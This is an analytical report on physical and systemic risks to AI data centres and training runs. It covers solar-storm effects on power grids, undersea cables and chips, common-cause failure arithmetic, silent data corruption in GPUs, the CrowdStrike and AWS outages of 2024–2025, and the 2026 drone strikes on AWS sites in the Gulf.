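A workshop of the US National Academy of Sciences warned in 2008 that a severe storm could damage grids on an unprecedented scale and cause long blackouts. In 2013, analysts at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, expected a storm like that of 1859 to affect 20 to 40 million people for between 16 days and one to two years, according to *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (2021). Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues reached an even larger total in 2014, assuming that the worst-hit areas would lose 10% of their electricity and that replacing the transformers would take a year. In 2017, Oughton and colleagues estimated daily losses for four hypothetical American blackouts.

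More recently, Oughton and colleagues built a model that traces a storm's effects from the magnetic field to the economy. They fitted lognormal distributions to the strongest ground fields in storms between 1985 and 2024, extrapolated to 100-year and 250-year storms, and calculated the currents at 10,464 American substations. Much of the data on individual transformers is proprietary, so they drew transformer types and ages at random many times. They then assigned each substation a probability of failure, matched people to their nearest substation, and used tables of trade between industries to estimate the lost output. The team published the results in *AGU Advances* in 2026, and Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports them.

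| Estimate | What it assumes | People without power | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2013 | A storm like that of 1859, with outages of 16 days to 1–2 years | 20–40 million | $0.6–2.6 trillion in total |
| Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues, 2014 | A storm like that of 1989, with a year to replace transformers | Not stated | $2.4–3.4 trillion worldwide in a year |
| Oughton and others, 2017 | Four hypothetical US blackouts | 8–66% of Americans | $6.2–41.5 billion a day |
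| Oughton and colleagues, 2026 | A 100-year storm, overheating only | 3.5 million | $1.22 billion a day |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2026 | A 250-year storm, overheating only | About 5 million | $1.81 billion a day |

Much of the gap disappears when the figures are converted to a cost per person per day without power. The 2026 results come to about $350, and those of 2017 to roughly $200 to $240. At $350, the lower Lloyd's total corresponds to 20 million people without power for 86 days, and the upper one to 40 million for 186 days. Both durations fall within the range Lloyd's assumed. The studies therefore roughly agree on what a day without electricity costs, but differ on how many people would lose it and for how long.

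The 2026 model does not estimate how long the outage would last. If everyone affected by the 250-year storm got power back after nine hours, as in Quebec, the loss would be about $0.7 billion. A month-long outage would raise it to $54 billion, and a year-long one to $660 billion. The last figure is unrealistic because the model counts a transformer malfunction, or a mistaken shutdown by the transformer's protection, as a substation failure, and operators could reverse many of those failures quickly.

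Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because the model covers overheating but not voltage collapse, cascading failures or the cost of restoring the grid. This kind of model would miss most of Quebec's blackout, which came from protective shutdowns and instability. But including such failures would mainly add short outages, which would raise the number of people affected much more than the number of days they spend without power.

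The model may also overstate overheating. Its storm scenarios expose every site to its own extreme field at the same moment, although Hapgood and colleagues find that intense disturbances are only a few hundred kilometres across. Its failure probabilities are also assumptions. In the Virginia version, Verma and colleagues set the current at which a transformer has a 50% chance of failing at about 45 to 125 amps per phase, depending on age and other factors. They base this range on the 75 amps at which the American planning standard for solar storms requires engineers to check a transformer for overheating. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that transformers fail at that level.

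The Virginia model does badly when checked against the storm of May 2024. It puts 323,000 Virginians at risk of losing power in that storm, with losses of $138 million a day (range $121 million to $153 million), but no such blackout happened. Its estimate for a 100-year storm, 339,000 people, is only 5% higher. The national model's currents also fit the measurements from May 2024 unevenly. At monitored sites in the Tennessee Valley, the correlation between modeled and measured currents ranged from 0.02, which is practically none, to 0.70.

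The figures also changed a good deal during revision. The project's first preprint gave losses of $6 billion to $10 billion a day, a revised one gave $2.04 billion for the 250-year storm, and the published version gave $1.81 billion. The model is still useful as the most complete attempt so far, but calling its estimate a "lower bound" claims too much.

*Geomagnetic storms*, an analysis from ALLFED, a non-profit organisation that studies global catastrophes, supports a more sceptical view. It estimates that even a 1-in-10,000-year storm would leave only about 1% of people in Europe and North America, still around ten million, without electricity for months or years. The estimate depends on the generous assumption that spares are available everywhere for a third of the large transformers. Long outages for several million people and shorter ones for many more seem to fit the evidence better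 than a continent without power for a year. The uncertainty remains wide because no storm of the 1859 class has struck a modern grid.

### Undersea cables

The fibres in an undersea cable carry light and need no electricity, but the light fades with distance. Repeaters along the cable boost it, powered by a copper conductor inside the cable. Supply stations on the two shores keep the current steady by adjusting their voltage. During a solar storm, the electrical potential of the ground can differ between the two shores, and the stations have to compensate.

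In 2021 the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi warned that a severe storm could burn out repeaters and split the internet into disconnected parts. *CosmicDancePro* (2026), a study of satellites in solar storms, repeats her estimate that 43% of undersea cables are vulnerable. Hapgood and colleagues reply that she significantly overstated the risk by assuming that cables carry storm currents as large as those in power grids. A cable's conductor has far more resistance than a transmission line. The resistance of a 6,600 km Atlantic cable is about 8,600 ohms, so even 1,000 volts would change the current by only about a tenth of an amp.

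In *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022) measured the supply voltage of four ocean cables over a month and compared it with the magnetic field near the shores. The two rose almost in proportion. Cable length made no clear difference, which they attribute to shielding by seawater. Extrapolating to a storm like that of 1859, they got just under 1,000 volts, compared with spare capacity of about 6,000 volts. The team works for Google, which has an interest in the reputation of such cables, and most of its data came from modest storms. However, a reading of about 300 volts from an Atlantic cable in March 1989 fits the trend.

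Hapgood and colleagues choose a more cautious worst case of 3,000 volts. They base it on a storm in February 1958, when the voltage on a cable between Scotland and Newfoundland peaked at 2,650 volts and then swung to 2,100 volts in the opposite direction within seven minutes. They still list damage to repeaters as a possible effect, although 3,000 volts is only half the spare capacity in the Google team's example.

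That margin depends on both shore stations working. In the same example, each station normally supplies 5,226 volts and can supply 12,000. If one failed, the other would have to supply all 10,452 volts, leaving only about 1,500 to spare, which is enough for the Google team's estimate but not for the British worst case. In that worst case, the supply would probably shut down until staff restarted it, since the team expects a supply pushed past its limit to switch off gently.

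Castellanos and colleagues conclude that the main danger to the internet is the power grid on land. *CosmicDancePro* supports this with an estimate that 65% of internet infrastructure depends on just ten large interconnected grids. However, a storm that blacks out part of one of these grids would not necessarily bring down the whole grid.

### Particle radiation and chips

Some solar eruptions also release protons that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light and arrive long before any magnetised cloud. The protons strike nitrogen and oxygen high in the atmosphere and produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground. A neutron that hits a chip can flip a bit in its memory or disrupt a calculation. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system also produce neutrons, which cause many of the everyday errors.

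Hapgood and colleagues estimate that radiation at ground level would rise 120-fold at the latitude of London in a 1-in-100-year event and 200-fold in a 1-in-150-year event. The largest rise instruments have recorded was 50-fold, at Leeds in February 1956. The neutron flux in the north of Scotland would be about five times that in London, because the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection there. Such events last between one and twelve hours, and in 1956 more than three-quarters of the particles came in the first hour, so operators would have little time to react.

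Suppose neutrons normally crash a large training run once a month. At 120 times the normal neutron rate, crashes would come every six hours, which would be a nuisance. If neutrons normally crash the run once a day, crashes would come every 12 minutes, and engineers might be unable to restart it before the next one. In that case, the run would make no progress until the radiation subsided, and would then resume from its last saved state. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, but an error elsewhere in a chip could alter a result without being detected.

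Physical damage is also possible. Hapgood and colleagues mention burnout in high-voltage devices, which are found in the equipment that converts power for servers, but they do not estimate how many would fail. Because the neutrons strike at random, two machines running the same calculation would rarely suffer the same error. Redundancy would therefore still help against these errors, even though the radiation would affect machines over a very wide area on the same day.

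A great magnetic storm can occur without a radiation event. The storm of 1859 left no sign of severe radiation in natural records such as tree rings and ice cores. Operators should estimate a separate probability for each hazard, while allowing for the chance that one active region on the sun produces both.

### What AI operators would lose

How a data centre fares in a blackout depends largely on how long the power is out. A large diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 100 megawatts needs about 600,000 litres a day. If its tanks hold enough for 48 hours, a blackout like Quebec's would use less than a fifth of the fuel. After two days the site would need about 20 tanker loads every day, and a gigawatt site would need 200. Hospitals and waterworks would compete for the same diesel, and fuel depots need electricity to pump it. Such deliveries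 might be feasible for a few sites in an otherwise working region, but it is hard to see how they could continue for months across a state with many data centres.

American operators in the East and the Upper Midwest have the most reason for concern. Oughton and colleagues find the highest chances of failure in the Upper Midwest, including Wisconsin and Minnesota, and along the Northeast coast. In Virginia, the risk is greatest around Richmond, roughly 150 km south of the state's main cluster of data centres. At one substation in Dinwiddie County, south of Richmond, Verma and colleagues' model gives an average of 186 amps per phase in a 100-year storm, about two and a half times the level that calls for a heating check. A voltage collapse that began there could spread north, but their model does not cover this.

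Texas, Oregon and Japan lie outside the zones of highest hazard. Researchers who estimated the cost of a day-long blackout of the Tokyo region cautioned that a solar storm was very unlikely to cause one. Virginia and Wisconsin both contain high-risk ground, so an operator in Virginia would be better off with spare capacity in Texas, Oregon or Japan than in Wisconsin.

Most of the loss would come from interruption, since the chips would mostly survive and training runs could resume later. The expensive part most at risk is probably the large transformer that connects a site to the transmission grid. Without it, a data centre full of working chips could stand idle for months. Oughton and colleagues leave backup power at data centres out of their calculation. Backup power would reduce the losses, though running generators for long periods also costs money.

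Grid operators may also cut off supply to protect transformers. Verma and colleagues simulated disconnecting three small groups of substations around Richmond for six hours. Disconnecting one group increased total losses in 10 of 12 storms, because the currents moved to other parts of the grid. Only one group helped in every storm, and the team had chosen it partly by its performance in three of those storms. A data centre inside a disconnected group would lose grid power for hours even though nothing had broken, but its generators should be able to cover the outage.

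Warnings would help with some of this. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, American forecasters can give hours to days of notice of a storm. That is long enough to save the state of a training run, fill the fuel tanks and prepare to move users elsewhere. But the warnings lack practical detail about how strong the effects will be and where, so an operator with data centres in several regions may not know which to protect.

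## How shared faults defeat backups in chips, software and clusters

Spare capacity in Texas protects an operator in Virginia from a solar storm because the storm is unlikely to disable both sites. Many backups lack this separation. Two servers may run the same software, and two chips may come from the same production run. The usual calculation for backups ignores such links, so it makes systems look safer than they are.

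### The arithmetic of a second unit

If two power supplies fail independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million.

The reliability analyst K. N. Fleming introduced a simple correction in 1975, the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describe it as perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. The model divides each unit's failures into two kinds. A fraction β (the Greek letter beta) comes from a shared cause and hits all the units at once, and the rest occur independently. If each unit has a failure chance p, the chance that both of two units fail is approximately

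((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p at 0.001 and β at 5%, the first term is 0.9 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. The total is about 51 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for independent units. The table shows the effect of adding a third unit.

| Beta | Chance that both of two units fail | Chance that all of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in a million | 0.001 in a million |
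| 5% | 50.9 in a million | 50.0 in a million |
| 12% | 120.8 in a million | 120.0 in a million |
| 20% | 200.6 in a million | 200.0 in a million |

The third unit cuts the risk a thousandfold if the units fail independently, but by less than 2% at a beta of 5%, because the shared cause disables it along with the others. Halving beta would reduce the risk far more than adding the third unit.

The model exaggerates this somewhat because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, it assumes that every common-cause failure disables all the units, however many there are. A heatwave might stop only two of three cooling pumps. The binomial failure rate model instead gives each unit some probability of failing in a shared shock. If that probability is 50% and each unit's own failure rate is unchanged, adding a third unit would roughly halve the risk, from about 26 to 13 in a million, which is still far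 less than a 1,000-fold reduction.

Testing standby equipment more often helps, but it helps less when faults share a cause. A fault in a standby generator can stay hidden until the next test, so on average it lasts for half the interval between tests. If each of two generators develops hidden faults at rate λ, a fraction β of these faults disable both, and tests are τ apart, the average chance that neither generator works is about ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2. Testing twice as often cuts the first term, for independent faults, to a quarter, but only halves the second, for shared faults.

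### Why estimates of beta tend to be too low

Engineers can estimate beta from expert judgement, a checklist or failure records. With Humphreys' 1987 checklist, they rate eight features of a system, such as the separation of the units and the quality of operating procedures. The worst ratings give a beta of 30% and the best 0.1%. The 37-question checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves and other devices that carry out a safety action. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

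Failure records suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend betas of 11% to 20% for seven groups of equipment, including shutdown valves and gas detectors, where the industry's 2013 handbook had given 5% to 7%. All seven new values are higher than any the IEC checklist can produce.

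Hauge and colleagues attribute the earlier figures largely to expert judgement and data from nuclear plants. Small samples can also produce low estimates. If beta is 5%, a site that has recorded 20 failures has a 36% chance of having seen no common-cause failure, in which case its engineers might reasonably think that their units are independent. In the Norwegian study, some installations did have no common-cause failures for a given type of equipment, while others had a great many.

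These percentages are for valves and detectors, many of them exposed to salt and weather, so they don't apply directly to servers. But machines with identical hardware and software probably don't fail much more independently than gas detectors do.

### Correlation and coupling

Two different problems can make a large computer system fragile. Correlation means that one cause breaks many parts, for example a design flaw, a bad batch or a faulty software update. Coupling means that one broken part stops or spoils a whole job. (Reliability engineers use "coupling factor" for a feature that several units share, such as their design or location, which belongs under correlation as defined here.)

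Training a large model is tightly coupled, so the job stops often even when each chip is reliable and all failures are independent. Meta reported in 2024 that training its language model Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common accelerators for AI) had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It traced roughly three-quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At that rate, a single GPU, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, would cause an interruption only once in five or six years.

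Ordinary hardware faults happen every day at this scale, and engineers plan for them. Meta kept effective training time above 90% by regularly saving the state of the run and automating most restarts. Only correlated faults are wild cards. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs with 2% more in reserve would have 320 spares. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, these would last about 40 days even if every interruption destroyed a GPU and nobody repaired any. But a defect in a batch that made up 5% of the cluster would disable 800 GPUs at once.

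Answering users' requests is much less coupled, since each group of servers works separately and the loss of one affects few users. But it is just as exposed to correlated failures, because a faulty driver can stop a thousand servers whether or not they are connected.

### Chips that return wrong answers

Silent data corruption makes coupling worse because the job continues with wrong numbers instead of stopping. Radiation, such as from a solar storm, can cause it in a healthy chip, but most of the recent evidence concerns defective or worn chips. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese creator of TikTok. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy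 use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance until some calculations come out wrong.

The usual safeguards did not reveal these faults. Error-correcting memory protects stored data but not arithmetic. Temperatures, clock speeds and error counters on the defective GPUs looked the same as on healthy ones. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of silent corruption at ByteDance because it has error correction, but a second team at the company found a flipped bit in one GPU's memory that the error correction missed.

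Many of the faults appear only in particular calculations, and some appear only rarely even then, so a general stress test can easily miss them. One GPU made mistakes only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. When engineers repeated the work that had first exposed a fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million attempts.

Engineers may also mistake the fault for a software bug. In one case, the ByteDance team started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. The loss, a measure of the model's error, jumped in the first two runs but not in the third and fourth. It jumped again in four later runs, each time at a new step. A bug in the code would normally recur at the same step, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. Teams can spend days or weeks searching correct code for an error before they identify the hardware as the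 cause.

### How one wrong number reaches every copy of the model

In each training step, the program calculates gradients, which it uses to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In large jobs, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. They average their gradients at every step and then all make the same change to the weights. If one chip produces a wrong gradient, the error enters the average and changes every copy in the same way, so the other copies cannot serve as backups against it.

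Averaging across copies of a model reduces an error in one copy, but some errors are too large for this to help. AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the remaining digits. Flipping one of the seven digit bits changes the number by at most half. Flipping the fifth exponent bit from the bottom multiplies or divides it by 65,536, and flipping the top exponent bit can make it too large for the format. Averaging over 1,000 copies cannot offset a 65,536-fold increase.

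In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications on a single GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Faults in the forward pass did little lasting harm, but those in the backward pass corrupted the gradients directly.

Training programs usually scale down gradients whose combined length exceeds a limit. This prevented the worst outcomes in the experiments, but it fails when a fault makes the length infinite. The scaling factor is the limit divided by the length, so an infinite length makes it zero and erases every gradient. The program then changes the weights only by momentum, a running average of earlier gradients. One faulty chip in a distributed job could therefore waste a step's work by thousands of others. Altenbernd and colleagues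 infer this from the equations and did not test it across several machines.

They also measured the longer-term effect by introducing a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps, in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After 10,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. The faults had set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. This fault rate is a stress test and doesn't predict how often faults will occur in practice. In another experiment, with one fault per 1,000 steps, the loss was the same as without faults.

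Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran identical training on both, using software that made healthy machines agree exactly, so any difference had to come from the fault. In the worst case, the gradient error was 5.1% of the size of the gradients. During pre-training, when a model first learns from a large body of text, loss was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, but the models' weights steadily diverged.

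Drifting weights don't necessarily mean a worse model. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with about seven billion parameters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced a model about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and its answers differed from that model's no more than reshuffling the training data would cause. In one clear exception, a machine's loss jumped near the end of training on one set of questions, and the finished model got none of them right, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

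An accuracy of zero is easy to notice, but a slightly worse model would be much harder to trace to a bad chip, especially after a run too expensive to repeat. Ma and colleagues trained on one machine at a time and saw no jumps in the loss during pre-training, so their results can't show how often this happens in runs on thousands of machines.

### Finding the faulty chip

Standard tests do poorly on the faults that reach production. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed were defective. A method that searches for inputs likely to expose a fault found 37.5% of them. Hardware diagnostic tools found 30%, monitoring the loss or gradients for unusual changes found 25%, and a common stress test found 20%.

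Their own system, SDCHunter, repeats the actual work that went wrong. It splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data, and compares short fingerprints of the results passed between stages of the model. If the fingerprints differ and it is unclear which half is right, a third group of machines repeats the work. The job can resume within an hour without the suspect machines, while a more detailed offline comparison finds the faulty GPU. The software must perform every operation in a fixed order, because ordinary rounding differences would otherwise look like faults.

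SDCHunter found all the GPUs confirmed as faulty, but this result is partly circular, since many were confirmed only because SDCHunter had found them. In tests with artificial faults, it caught 91%. It starts only after a visible anomaly, so it cannot help with corruption that nobody notices.

The second ByteDance team built a system for that case. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe Aegis, which checks calculations while training continues. One check uses a property of matrix multiplication. If C = AB, and **1** is a column of ones, then C**1** adds up each row of C, and

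C**1** = A(B**1**)

The right-hand side gives the same sums without multiplying the full matrices again, so it takes little compute. If the two sides differ by more than rounding error, the chip may have made a mistake. Earlier attempts had trouble with rounding error because 16-bit results are coarse. Aegis instead adds up the more precise 32-bit values the chip holds before rounding.

Aegis's other check adds even less overhead. To save memory, training programs often discard results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The two versions should match bit for bit, so any difference reveals a fault. Aegis then confirms the fault with a check that takes more computation, which it runs when chips would otherwise be idle.

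Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. The other 15 could have continued unnoticed. At the rate for all 18 incidents, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Ma and colleagues cite a similar estimate from Google of one every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta recorded only six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days, but its count would not include corruption that nobody noticed.

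ByteDance saw 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, as engineers removed bad GPUs. The drop is encouraging, but 18 incidents are too few to rule out chance, and new faults will appear as chips age. Aegis checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time, and other methods found one faulty GPU that it had missed.

When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight faulty machines, the tests identified only two. An earlier study had reported a detection rate of about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to the strict stress tests their machines had passed before entering service, which left only faults that were hard to detect. The same probably applies to many of the GPUs in the other ByteDance study. The vendor's tests are worth running, but a GPU that passes them may still be defective.

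Altenbernd and colleagues propose a safeguard that needs less computation. It repeats the latest training step when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly. This restored the loss to its normal level in all three model sizes and added about 1% to the running time. The test favoured the safeguard because the researchers switched the fault off during the repeat, whereas a chip that made the same mistake twice would defeat it.

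All this evidence concerns independent faults, the routine part of the problem. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that SDCHunter cannot reach a correct verdict if every group of machines makes the same error. They consider this unlikely because the defective GPUs at ByteDance were rare and independent. That is reasonable for worn-out chips, but not for a design flaw. Intel's Pentium processor had such a flaw in 1994. Missing entries in a lookup table made every affected chip give the same wrong answer to certain divisions, so two such chips would have agreed with each other. Only a different kind of processor or another method of calculation would have exposed the mistake.

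### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Software can fail on many machines at once even more easily than hardware, because a company can change it on millions of machines within minutes. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. On Windows, Falcon runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon a new configuration file with rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows.

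CrowdStrike's root-cause report of August 2024 traces the crash to rules that could refer to 21 inputs when Falcon's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, which made Falcon read memory past the end of the input list and crash the machine.

Several of CrowdStrike's checks could have caught the mismatch, but they all missed it because of one assumption. Its tests used rules that accepted anything in the last position, as the earlier live rules did. The program that validated new files assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs. More tests of the same kind would also have passed, just as a third power supply adds little protection when the same cause can disable all three.

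The Windows machines running Falcon all shared the faulty file and the code that read it. A standby server in another country gave no protection if it also ran Falcon on Windows and was online during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines did not crash, because the file went only to Windows machines. Recovery was slow because many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported on July 29 that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

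Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon itself but not these rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone quickly to stop new attacks. The company has since introduced staged releases. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. But when a file is good, staging makes the other 99% wait longer for protection.

Large AI clusters mostly run Linux, so this update would not have affected them. But their operators install the same drivers, firmware and monitoring programs on thousands of machines, and a fault in any of these could have the same effect. Using different software on different machines reduces that risk, but Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid such diversity because it makes systems more complex and can lead to maintenance mistakes.

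### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds the availability zones in each region to fail independently, but on October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault affected the whole us-east-1 region in northern Virginia. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, when programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The database was still running, but its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses, was empty.

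Amazon's published account describes how this happened. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a plan listing the addresses the name should lead to. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans, each in a different availability zone so that updates can continue if a zone fails. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, that check was out of date. Meanwhile a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. The slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor then deleted, removing every address for the database. The resulting inconsistency prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

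The shared component was the DNS entry, which all three Enactors could change. Spreading them over three zones protected against the loss of a building but not against a flaw in how they worked together. The failure could not have happened without this redundancy, because a lone Enactor would have had no other to interfere with.

Coupling then prolonged the outage. Engineers had restored the DNS entry by 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not reliably start new virtual servers. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers keeps a temporary lease on each one and depends on DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them all but fell behind, and new attempts expired before it could finish them. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. The database fault had lasted less than three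 hours, but it disrupted server launches for 14, until they returned to normal at 1:50 p.m.

Virtual servers that were already running mostly stayed up. An AI service could have continued if it had enough capacity in place and did not depend on the affected services, but operators who needed more servers as demand rose could not start them. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those, although the copies lagged behind. Other regions also depended partly on us-east-1. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-warehouse service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups through us-east-1.

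## Attacks, grid failures and weather that disable several data centres

Amazon's October 2025 outage damaged no buildings, and server launches returned to normal the next day. Drones, storms and heatwaves can damage data centres or cut off power and cooling at several sites at once. Repairs can take months, and customers may never recover some of their data.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

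On March 1 and 2, 2026, at the start of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking nearby. The insurance broker Howden considers this the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres, according to a Hungarian news report (Világgazdaság, 2026, *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked because of Amazon's support for the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

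Amazon had built both regions to survive the loss of one availability zone. AWS's *Now Open*, the launch announcement for Bahrain, said that three zones would let customers meet their business continuity and disaster recovery needs. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that the zones in an AWS region are physically separate but within 100 km of one another. That separation usually keeps a fire or a burst water main from affecting more than one zone, but it does not protect against an attacker who can reach the whole area. The guards, fences and cameras at the sites were there to stop intruders.

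The AWS status log (2026) shows how the design failed in the UAE. At 12:51 UTC on March 1, AWS reported what it at first described as a localised power issue in one of the three zones. Nearly five hours later, it explained that objects had struck the data centre and started a fire. The fire department had shut off power to the building and its generators while fighting the fire, so the site lost both its main and backup supplies.

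The other two zones kept the region running for about 17 hours. S3, Amazon's storage service, worked normally, and AWS said that customers who had spread their applications across the zones were unaffected. Customers who still had to move had more difficulty, because high demand made new servers slow to start and errors in the networking system stopped many customers from transferring internet addresses from failed servers to working ones. AWS fixed the last of these problems about 13 hours after its first report.

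About four hours later a second zone lost power. Many S3 requests then failed, and customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, even in the zone that still had power. The log shows that UAE customers had most of a day between the two failures, although TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew as it learned more about the damage.

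| Date in 2026 | State of the UAE region | AWS's estimate of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | One zone without power | Several hours |
| March 2 | Two zones without power | At least a day |
| April 30 | Unable to run customers' applications reliably | Several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in the first zone lost for good | No date |

The drones may have hit few of the servers directly. The Czech report *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, from Centrum.cz, summarises an internal Amazon document that Business Insider obtained. In the worst-hit building, 14 racks of servers were out of service and another five had some damage. A large data centre can hold thousands of racks. But the building also had structural damage, failed cooling and water from the firefighting, any of which can keep undamaged servers switched off. The document describes the hit on the second building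 as indirect, whereas AWS said drones had struck both buildings directly.

The outcome was worse in Bahrain, where one zone failed in March and a second failed in April, taking the whole region offline. AWS had advised customers to leave after the first failure, and most did so before the second. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces AWS's status notices, including its admission that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand. AWS cannot restore anything that customers kept only in Bahrain, and it plans its next update for early 2027.

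In the UAE, AWS lists only five of about 140 affected services as back to normal. Those still disrupted include Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train and run their own.

### Which customers recovered

How customers fared depended largely on whether they could move their systems out of the region. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported that its app was unavailable because of a regional IT disruption, although The Stack notes that the bank did not name AWS.

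Kong, which sells software for managing traffic between programs, tried to move to other zones in Bahrain, but its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that critical AWS services there were not responding. Kong's recovery plan depended on services in the same region as the outage. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* describes a similar problem for users of its database service. Once Bahrain was offline, they could not move their databases out, restore them from backups or recover data held only there.

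The distance between data centres did the most to limit the damage. Earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world, but Chan reports that the disruption from the strikes appeared to stay local. It also helped that customers in Bahrain had several weeks between the loss of the first zone and the second. An AI company that had kept the only copy of its model in Bahrain would have had to train it again.

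### Building and insuring in a war zone

Work has generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI construction in the Gulf, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But developers' boards have become more cautious about new commitments, and the consultant Tahir Gok told EnterpriseAM that it was too early to judge the market.

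The UAE may spread its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus over sites around the country instead of putting it all on 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, Reuters reported. The plan is not final and would not affect the first gigawatt, which is already under construction. Dispersal can limit the damage from an attack. If five drones get through and each disables one site, an operator with 25 equal sites loses a fifth of its capacity, while an operator with five sites loses all of it. But 25 scattered sites could need many air-defence systems, whereas one system might cover a single campus.

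Security analysts also suggest jamming equipment and nets, which are fairly cheap, and interceptor missiles or underground construction, which are expensive. The UAE is considering underground sites, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware). Oracle has become reluctant to disclose where its new Gulf data centres are, an executive says in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (The National, 2026). Secrecy may delay an attacker, but Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, points out that data centres are sprawling and visible on Google Maps.

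Oracle's customers now also ask about a "digital embassy", an arrangement that lets an operator move a country's data and computing abroad while keeping them under that country's control. This addresses a problem with sovereignty rules: a government that requires its data to stay at home may be preventing the only kind of backup that would survive an attack on its territory. Banks would need their regulators' approval for such a move.

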